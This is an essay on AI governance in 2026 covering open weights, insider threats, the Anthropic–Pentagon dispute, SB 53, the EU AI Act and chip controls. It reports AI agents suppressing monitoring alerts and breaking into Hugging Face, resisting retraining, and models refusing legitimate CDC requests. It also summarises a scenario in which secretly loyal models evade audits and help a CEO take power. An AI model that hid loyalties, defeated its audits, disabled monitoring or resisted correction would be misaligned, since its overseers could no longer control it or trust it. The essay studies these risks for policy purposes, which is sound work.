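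The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the gain the new model would otherwise have made.

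The 9.5-point fall in the model's test score doubled its failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, which could matter in an attack with many steps. If an attack required ten successful steps in a row, and the test scores were the chance of success at each one, the unfiltered model would complete the attack 37% of the time and the filtered model 12%. If each model could retry a failed step once, with the same chance of success, the figures would rise to 91% and 69%. The removal therefore does much less against an agent that keeps trying, and the FBI lists rapid changes to failed requests among the typical signs of an AI-driven attack.

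The model probably kept most of its hacking ability because hacking draws on general programming and reasoning skills, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Biology may be a better candidate for removal, because much of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon is specialised and few customers would miss it. The hacking score is not evidence for or against this.

Removing material from the training data affects every user, including defenders who want the model to find flaws in their own software. It also requires the developer to decide in advance what is dangerous, and correcting a mistake may be expensive because it can mean repeating part of the training. A determined actor can try to teach the model what the developer left out. That takes material, computing power and skill, so the removal will stop some people who could otherwise have asked a chatbot.

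### Why nobody can recall a model's weights

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. If it discovers that the model is more dangerous than it thought, it can warn people and publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone delete the old one. A company that runs its model on its own computers could add a filter or close an attacker's account the same day. Moonshot cannot do either for copies that run on other people's computers, and people who have the weights can also remove the model's safeguards.

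ARTEX, a hacking framework rather than a model, illustrates the problem. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse. A count described by The Hacker News found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the takedown. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, but taking down the original did not stop the software from spreading. Model weights are also files, so people can copy them in the same way.

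A company that is unsure how dangerous its model is has a good reason to delay publishing the weights. If further tests go well, it has lost only a few months, whereas it can do very little if it publishes first and the tests go badly. Waiting only helps if somebody uses the time to learn more about the model or to prepare for its release.

An attacker may need only one such model, so the first release at each new level of ability matters most, and any of several companies can make that release.

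### The case for open weights

Defenders benefit from open weights too. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers and search its network for weaknesses without sending a list of them to an outside company. No supplier can cut off the hospital's access during a dispute. Security researchers can study how the model works, and penetration testers can use it for lawful jobs that a company's filters might block. Defenders not selected for a programme such as Project Glasswing may have no other capable model for this work.

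Open weights also spread power, and the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues saw concentrated power as a serious risk in itself. If only a few companies controlled the most capable models, they could decide who may use them and on what terms, and a government could pressure all of them at once. Publishing weights makes both harder, although running the largest models at scale still requires expensive computers.

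In December 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one widely used index on 3 December. Supporters of openness can point out that this gap gives defenders a head start with better tools. But because the gap is short, it also limits what developers of closed models can achieve by restricting access. If a similar open-weight model appears six months later, the restriction has delayed outsiders' access to those capabilities by only six months.

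The disagreement about cyberattacks therefore depends largely on how quickly defenders use their head start. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But a fix protects only the organisations that install it. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the same agency, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Most of the autumn's attacks succeeded by exploiting weaknesses that the victims could have fixed beforehand, which supports his view.

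The case for publishing a model's weights is weaker if the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, while developing a vaccine and giving it to millions of people takes months or years. Defenders would also gain less from having the weights, because a developer can give vetted laboratories access to the model without publishing it.

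## Leaders and insiders

The people who run the filters, account checks and access limits that keep outsiders from misusing a model can usually switch them off. Insiders also don't need to steal a password or set up a fake company to get access. An engineer at an AI company may be able to change a chatbot's instructions. A chief executive can use a model months before customers do, perhaps in a "helpful-only" version, which never refuses a request.

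Government officials can have similar freedom. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude model for national security work. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful use and sometimes intervene, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic sets rules for the Pentagon by contract but has no technical means of enforcing them.

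### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

People who seize power illegally have always needed many others to help them, and even an established dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers to keep doing their jobs. Some of these people may refuse. In August 1991, for example, hardliners tried to overthrow the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

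Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A leader no longer needs the consent of soldiers and officials if AI systems can do their work. Most of the surveyed safety leaders wanted more work on this kind of human takeover.

In the simplest version, the systems openly obey one person. A president might replace army units with drones that take orders only from him. Loyalty could also be secret. Someone who controls a model's training could make it behave normally until it has a chance to help him. The model could also pass this loyalty on to successors it helps train. An army or ministry might then rely on a model that serves somebody else.

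A few people at the leading company may be able to overpower a government even if their AI system has no special loyalty to them. This could happen if only they have access to a system that far surpasses human experts at hacking, planning and weapons design, and the government has nothing comparable.

The least plausible part of this scenario is that machines will replace the people who carry weapons. Armies adopt new equipment slowly, and a plotter can't occupy a parliament with hacking and planning alone. But a plotter might not need to replace a whole army if a small automated force could take the capital before anyone else reacted. Opponents may also have good AI systems, so the danger depends heavily on how unequal access to AI is.

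A plotter who replaces his human helpers with AI loses the people who could have restrained it. If the AI is misaligned, he may lose control of it, as Bensinger's would-be dictator does. This risk is a reason for him to hesitate, but it doesn't make his attempt any safer for everyone else.

### A chief executive takes control

The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* draws heavily on the Forethought report and turns its argument into a story. By July 2027 a fictional company, OpenBrain, has hundreds of thousands of AI programmers that outperform people. Its chief executive fears that the government will push him aside once officials understand what he has built. He asks a helpful-only model, which runs without monitoring or logs, whether he could make the company's other AI systems secretly loyal to him.

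In August he goes ahead. He already holds many administrative permissions, and gets the rest from a few submissive employees by telling them he is investigating insider threats. With the monitoring disabled, copies of his model retrain the company's systems on corrupted data. The next model, Agent-4, appears to follow the company's rules but works for him.

The President then puts OpenBrain under an oversight committee, and the chief executive loses his special access. This makes no difference, because Agent-4 is already building its successor, Agent-5, and giving it the same loyalty. In early 2028 the government transfers rival projects' computing power to OpenBrain. The rivals distrust OpenBrain's chief executive and insist on auditing Agent-5, but it recognises and defeats their tests.

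By late 2028, Agent-5 is spreading through the economy and the government. It designs software for autonomous weapons, hides weaknesses in that software, and quietly promotes the chief executive on social media. One of his allies wins the presidential election and makes him an adviser. He could probably stage a military coup but doesn't need to. He replaces the other advisers with people loyal to him and rules through the president.

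Members of the AI Futures Project have guesses ranging from 2% to 20% for the chance that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator, if AI systems do not themselves take over. Allowing for the possibility of AI takeover lowers these figures. For example, someone who thought AI takeover was 40% likely, and gave a chief executive a 10% chance if it did not happen, would put the overall chance of such a dictatorship at 6%. The group thinks the probability would be higher if it included takeovers by several people acting together.

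The story assumes that developers have solved alignment, but that nobody can reliably check a system's goals. The AI Futures Project acknowledges a tension between these assumptions, since it is unclear how developers could instil goals they cannot inspect, and adds that the first assumption may well be false. The chief executive could not reliably tell whether a system was loyal to him or merely using him. That uncertainty might deter a cautious plotter, but probably not an overconfident one.

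The group also assumes that one company is well ahead of its rivals and that its chief executive wants power badly enough to commit a serious crime. A long series of steps then has to succeed. If there were six, each with a 70% chance of success, the chance that all would succeed would be only 12%. But a chief executive who failed at one step might find another route, so the low probability is a better reason to doubt the story's details than to dismiss the risk.

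The early steps depend on poor internal security, which a company can improve. The AI Futures Project thinks stopping insiders from planting secret loyalties would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment.

### Unauthorised changes to Grok

In 2025 xAI twice disclosed that someone had changed the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, without permission. In February users found that the instructions directed Grok to ignore sources accusing Donald Trump or Elon Musk, xAI's founder, of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, another founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone. The company reversed it.

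On 14 May Grok began replying to posts on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed within hours because the remarks appeared in unrelated conversations, such as ones about baseball. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions at about 3.15 that morning to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It then began publishing the instructions, promised extra checks so that employees could not change them without review, and announced a 24-hour monitoring team.

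xAI already had a review process in May, and by its own account somebody got around it. A rule that staff should ask a colleague is therefore not enough if the software still accepts a change from one person. Outsiders also caught both changes only because the results were conspicuous. They might never have noticed a small bias in how Grok described a tax policy. A loyalty trained into a model's weights would be harder still to find, because nobody can read it as they can read written instructions. The harm from Grok was minor compared with a coup, but the case is good evidence that a leading AI company can fail to control who changes a widely used system.

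### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known dispute over limits on authorised users began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, both of which had always applied to the Pentagon. On 24 February 2026 the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

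Two days later, Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He said the threats contradicted each other because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The company received his formal letter on 4 March, and it was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Also on 4 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote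 that the two sides were "very close".

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and courts have reached opposite conclusions about them. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation made under one of the laws and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it.

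Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. The law in this case is also broader than the one in Lin's case, which concerned the risk that an "adversary" would sabotage or subvert a system. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the appeals court needed to find only a risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive.

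The second designation therefore remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

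### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to gain "veto power" over military decisions that belong to the elected president and the people he appoints. The government also has a practical concern that commanders cannot plan around a tool that may refuse to work. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates.

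Amodei agrees that the government, not a private company, makes military decisions, and says that Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation. He argues that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved. He also argues that surveillance law has not kept up with AI. Agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a full picture of anybody's life, and a contract that allowed every lawful use would allow this.

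The appeals court took seriously the possibility that a model could shut down during an operation. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The appeals judges answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. This is a fair point, but the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each version before approving it, so they have a good chance of finding an unwelcome restriction before anyone relies on the model in battle.

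Anthropic has a good case on weapons, because a manufacturer may know better than its customer where a product fails. On surveillance, it is using a contract to fill what it sees as a gap in the law, although Amodei was not elected to do that. But without the contract, the officials who want to use the system would also decide what the law allows. A later defence secretary might use Claude for either purpose, even though NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon does not intend to.

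Both sides accept that the Pentagon may buy from another company, so one company's refusal is a weak check on a government. Hegseth told Anthropic that none of his many other suppliers had ever raised the concerns it did. He needs only one supplier that will accept his terms.

The designation may also discourage other companies from refusing. Karen Henderson, the dissenting appeals judge, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

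### Checks on people with access

OpenBrain's chief executive succeeds because he can get enough permissions to retrain the company's models without anyone noticing. A company could prevent this by requiring two people to approve any change to a model's training, instructions or monitoring, and by having its software reject any change that only one person has approved.

The person asking for a change must not be able to choose who approves it. Suppose one employee in ten would agree to an improper request, and employees decide independently. An executive who can ask any of twenty employees then has an 88% chance of finding at least one who will agree. If only one named person can approve the change, the chance is 10%. The approver also needs some protection from dismissal by the executive.

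Requiring two people to make a change slows work down, which is a serious problem when a model misbehaves in the middle of the night. A company could reduce the delay by letting one person tighten a model's safeguards but requiring two to loosen them.

Approval rules are hard to enforce if a leader can delete the evidence of breaking them. A company could automatically send an outside body a record of each change to its AI systems, in a form that nobody at the company could edit. The record would be valuable to spies and competitors, and it would be useless unless somebody qualified read it. The AI Futures Project goes further and wants tamper-proof oversight of every employee at the companies building the most advanced AI. A leader with access to those records could use them to find out who had been talking to a regulator. Recording only changes to AI systems, not employees' conversations,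 would avoid most of this problem.

Publishing a model's instructions, as xAI did after May 2025, lets anyone check whether the instructions seem to favour one person. It may also help attackers find weaknesses and competitors copy the work. A dishonest company could publish one set and use another. The AI Futures Project suggests that a chief executive might rewrite the internal version to resolve conflicts in his favour, then publish a summary that leaves this out. An independent auditor could compare the two versions, but neither would reveal a loyalty hidden in the model's weights.

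Employees may notice what auditors miss, and they are more likely to report it if the company cannot sue or dismiss them. Whistleblower protection also has drawbacks. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, some may expose real secrets, and managers may respond by telling fewer people what they are doing. A confidential channel to a small group with security clearance would limit leaks. Whistleblowers will also become less useful as AI takes over more of a company's research, because fewer people will see the work. At OpenBrain, AI systems do most of the research and monitoring, so almost nobody could notice the plot.

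Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, as some of the people those systems replace might have done. A model could decline to plant a secret loyalty, for instance, or to hide a change from the company's overseers. The AI Futures Project suggests that powerful models should have to follow the same rules inside the company as outside, so that a leader can't use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks these refusals. However, safety testers use such versions to find out what a model could do if somebody removed its refusals, so they would need supervised access to one.

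Models also refuse requests they should fulfill. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government and other companies to fix the problem. Judging whether an order is lawful may be even harder for a model, because the person giving it can lie about the circumstances. In a disputed election or a coup, two people may each claim to be the lawful president.

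A model that can refuse its owner is also harder to correct. Suppose a developer discovers that its model misunderstands what the law allows, and tries to retrain it. If the model treats the retraining as an unlawful order, it may resist, and the developer could find it hard to tell this resistance from misalignment. One compromise is to train models to decline tasks but never to resist being retrained or switched off. A leader who controlled the retraining could then remove the refusals, unless he needed the approval of someone he could not choose or dismiss.

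## What regulation can do against a determined actor

A determined actor is a person, company or state willing to break rules and accept heavy losses to reach its aim. A chief executive can often rewrite her company's rules. The law is harder for her to change, but she may decide to break it.

A rule can still affect a determined actor in four ways. It can deter him if the likely punishment outweighs what he hopes to gain. It can deny him the means, for example by stopping him from buying the chips he needs. It can help others detect what he is doing, and it can delay him while they prepare.

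| | Careless company | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deter | Works if the penalty is large compared with the profit | Works on thieves who fear prison, but hardly at all on people willing to die | Weak, because nobody can arrest a government |
| Deny means | Strong, if the company needs permission to release a model | Useful for scarce materials and hosted models, weak once a model's weights are public | Partial, because a state can make, steal or smuggle what it cannot buy |
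| Detect | Strong, because staff and records can reveal what happened | Moderate, because purchases and accounts leave traces | Weak, and often dependent on spies and defectors |
| Delay | Until the company meets the conditions | Until the group finds another supplier | Sometimes years |

### What is already law

California's SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

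*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, puts most of its duties on large developers. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have used, or plan to use, more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a summary of each new model's catastrophic risks when they release it. They must also report the risks of models they use internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

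SB 53 mainly helps with detection, because it does not prohibit a company from releasing a dangerous model. The company must follow its own framework, but OpenAI's framework, for instance, leaves the final decision to the chief executive. If the chief executive described the risks honestly, releasing a model after an alarming test result would probably be legal.

SB 53's rules on reporting incidents also have gaps. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. SB 53 might therefore not have required OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Before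 passing the bill, the California Legislature narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

Legislators also removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, which now cover only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer outside that group who discovered a secret loyalty by chance would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so it would have been little use in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

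The European Union's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Their duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which gives it some power to deny access to models as well as to detect danger.

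In June 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in courts and schools, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Those rules are separate from the Act's duties on general-purpose models. Gardhouse and colleagues expect enforcement to be difficult because national authorities share it with the EU's AI Office and governments struggle to hire enough technical experts. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does little to restrain a European government.

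CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among American states and other countries that developers should have to write and publish safety frameworks. Such rules suit a careless company, because regulators can find it and it has a reputation to protect. They do little to restrain a criminal group using an open-weight model, which has no framework to publish.

### The deterrence sum

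If an actor cares only about money, a rule deters it when

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the authorities detect and punish the violation, F is the penalty, and G is the expected gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose the chief executive whose rival is about to launch could earn her company an extra $100 million by releasing its model a month early, in violation of its published framework. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. Even if she were certain to be caught, the company would come out $99 million ahead after paying the penalty for one violation. A court could count several violations, but it would have to find at least a hundred to wipe out the gain.

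A gain of that size is plausible. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's November 2026 share listing valued the company at $1.3 trillion. If an early release raised that value by 0.01%, shareholders would gain $130 million.

Other penalties would change the result. SB 53's maximum penalty was $10 million before legislators reduced it. The earlier bill had much steeper penalties, up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table assumes a model that cost $1 billion in computing and a company with annual revenue of $50 billion.

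| Rule | Maximum penalty | Chance of punishment needed to outweigh a $100 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | Impossible with one violation |
| SB 53 before the reduction | $10 million | Impossible with one violation |
| SB 1047, first violation | $100 million | Certainty would only cancel the gain |
| SB 1047, later violations | $300 million | More than 33% |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | More than 7% |

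Regulators rarely impose the maximum penalty, so the chance of punishment would have to be higher than these figures to deter a company. But a company that breaks the law may also lose customers and staff, and its shareholders may sue. Many managers would obey simply because it is the law. SB 53 therefore probably deters more than this calculation implies, though mostly among companies that were not very determined.

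When regulators fine a company for breaking a rule, the person who chose to break it may keep her bonus. A threat to her own money or freedom could deter her more than a larger fine on the company would.

The threat of punishment hardly deters somebody who wants to destroy civilisation and expects to die in the attempt. The risk of detection can still influence such a person, as Aum Shinrikyo's apparent fear of a traceable purchase suggests. Sanctions can punish a government for its actions, but leaders who think their survival depends on a weapon may accept almost any punishment to get it.

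### Three bills before Congress

In December 2026, Congress was considering three proposals that would go further than SB 53. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system for advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They would not override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main power | Functions |
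|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Detect; deny in serious cases |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No advanced model could go on release without approval | Deny and delay; detect |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government could set safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow | All four |

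Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has changed most since its introduction. In July she and the Republican Jay Obernolte presented a version that would have let federal rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures override new state laws, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favoured the bill. By November Trahan had changed the bill so that the federal rules set a minimum that states could exceed. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

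Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim and his co-authors think the Act's licensing system would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. A licence is much better than a fine at restraining a company that expects to profit from breaking the rules, because it stops the release before the company can profit, but it does little to restrain a group that never applies for one.

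Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development and with self-improving AI. Under the draft, CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. That would at least give outsiders a chance to catch someone like the chief executive of the fictional OpenBrain, who corrupted the next model long before any customer used it.

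Developers would also be liable under the SAFE AI Act if their models took unintended actions against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that the bill would create civil penalties, as well as emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The emergency powers would start almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, which would be July 2028 if it passed into law in January 2027.

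How well any of these systems worked would depend on the people doing the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, under a similar proposal, a requirement to pass government tests would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The government would also have to compete with those developers for the same specialists.

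Some outside checks may arrive before Congress acts. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. In California, advisers are considering whether to place independent experts inside the companies to verify their safety work, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

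A power to block models could be misused. A president could hold up one company's model until its managers became more cooperative, while quickly approving a friendlier company's. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this easy to imagine. Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons for each decision, and letting companies appeal quickly to a court, would reduce the danger but also slow the regulator down. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "due process", and it is worth checking how much of it applies to the emergency powers, under which officials would act fastest.

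### California's case against OpenAI

Governments can also go to court after something has gone wrong. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. He says OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards. He calls the company a "public nuisance" and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

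Much of the dispute concerns what OpenAI knew. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If he can prove it, the case is closer to a deliberate choice than to an accident. OpenAI replies that he has singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. But a risk the whole industry knew about was easier to foresee, which weakens that reply. Bonta counts the break-in among "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

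Taking away the profits from a violation is not enough to deter a company that thinks it might escape detection, because it keeps the money if it isn't caught. A company that could gain $100 million and sees a 50% chance of being caught would expect to make $50 million by going ahead. To deter it, a court would have to take the profits and add a penalty of more than $100 million. If the chance of being caught rose to 80%, an extra penalty of just over $25 million would be enough.

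Part of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, such as its report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer. This is a good reason to combine liability with compulsory reporting, so that a company cannot protect itself by staying silent.

A lawsuit also comes too late in the worst cases. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so a disaster costing ten times its value threatens it no more than one that bankrupts it. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no working court to hear the case.

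### Keeping chips out of reach

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Developers need at least tens of thousands of these chips to train a frontier model. Hardware is easier to control than software because few companies can make the chips and nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a file.

Smugglers still move large numbers of chips. Researchers at the think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how hard it is to track chips after their first sale.

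Buyers can get round the controls by going through a company in a country that faces fewer restrictions. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, about the diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. According to Hashim and colleagues, he said he had been unaware of the diversion. He had earlier told a reporter that he had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia sent to Megaspeed, and Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on whether this was true. A careful seller would need to know where its chips were months after delivery, which requires inspections or a way to locate the chips remotely.

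It is much harder to say how far the controls have slowed Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. His remark is fairly good evidence that the controls hurt at least one capable company. Yet Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models, which are only months behind the best closed ones.

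That gap is consistent with two accounts of the controls. They may have achieved little, since Chinese companies have nearly caught up anyway. Or those companies might already be level, or ahead, if they could have bought all the chips they wanted. The rules have also changed repeatedly. In December 2025, for example, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful chip that had been banned for export to China. Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have done under free trade, or under strict controls that stayed in place.

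Chip controls probably delay a state more than they stop it from getting chips. Suppose a government's developers need 100,000 chips to start a project and could buy them openly in four months. If smugglers can bring in only 10,000 a month, the project starts six months late. The delay shrinks as the country learns to make its own chips, which the controls give it a strong reason to do.

Chip controls do almost nothing to stop a criminal group from running an open-weight model, because the group needs only a few servers and can rent them under a false name.

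### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. Soviet leaders then secretly expanded their bioweapons programme. They created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

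The treaty gave nobody the right to inspect a suspicious laboratory. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The programme also did not depend on foreign suppliers who could have cut it off. The treaty therefore contained almost nothing to deter or stop a government that had decided to cheat.

Detection was also slow. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992, twenty years after the signing.

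The treaty still had some effect. Soviet leaders had to hide the programme behind civilian research and could not openly threaten anyone with the weapons. Once Pasechnik had revealed the programme, the American and British governments could accuse Moscow of breaking the treaty, and they used the accusation to press for visits to the laboratories. The treaty gave them no right to those visits, but their case would have been weaker if the programme had been legal.

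An agreement between governments to limit dangerous AI would have the same weakness without inspections. A large data centre is easier to see from a satellite than a fermenter inside a vaccine factory, but a satellite image does not show which model the computers are training. Inspectors would need access to the site or its records. Even then, people inside the project might be the best source of information, so it is valuable to protect and welcome those who come forward.

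### The A. Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a company that worked on uranium centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. He took designs and the names of suppliers back to Pakistan and helped it build nuclear weapons. From the late 1980s he and his partners sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

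Export controls existed throughout this period, but Khan's network got round them by buying parts that were not on the control lists, having others made in countries such as Malaysia, and shipping goods through Dubai. Each sale could look harmless to officials who saw only that one. Western intelligence agencies had suspected Khan for years, but the United States was reluctant to press Pakistan because it wanted the country's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

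In October 2003 Western governments had a ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. A. Q. Khan, whose network had supplied the parts, confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and the president pardoned him the next day. He spent about five years under house arrest, which is unlikely to deter anyone who might copy him.

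The controls still greatly delayed the network's customers. Libya had been buying from Khan since the 1990s and had received thousands of components, but it had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its program. Because it could not buy the equipment openly, it depended on a long chain of engineers, factories and shippers, and intelligence agencies found ways into that chain. The delay gave other governments time to find the shipment.

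This worked less well against more capable states. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Iran based its own centrifuges on the network's designs. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, though it made the bomb from plutonium and did not need Khan's machines.

Chip smugglers operate much like Khan's network, using front companies and shipping through third countries, so governments can use some of the same methods against them. They can watch the middlemen, compare records across borders and put pressure on countries with weak controls. These methods would not help much with stolen or published model weights. The *BBC China* took weeks to carry its cargo, while a thief can send a copy of a model abroad in hours, and the owner may not notice because the original is still there.

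### Is regulation futile?

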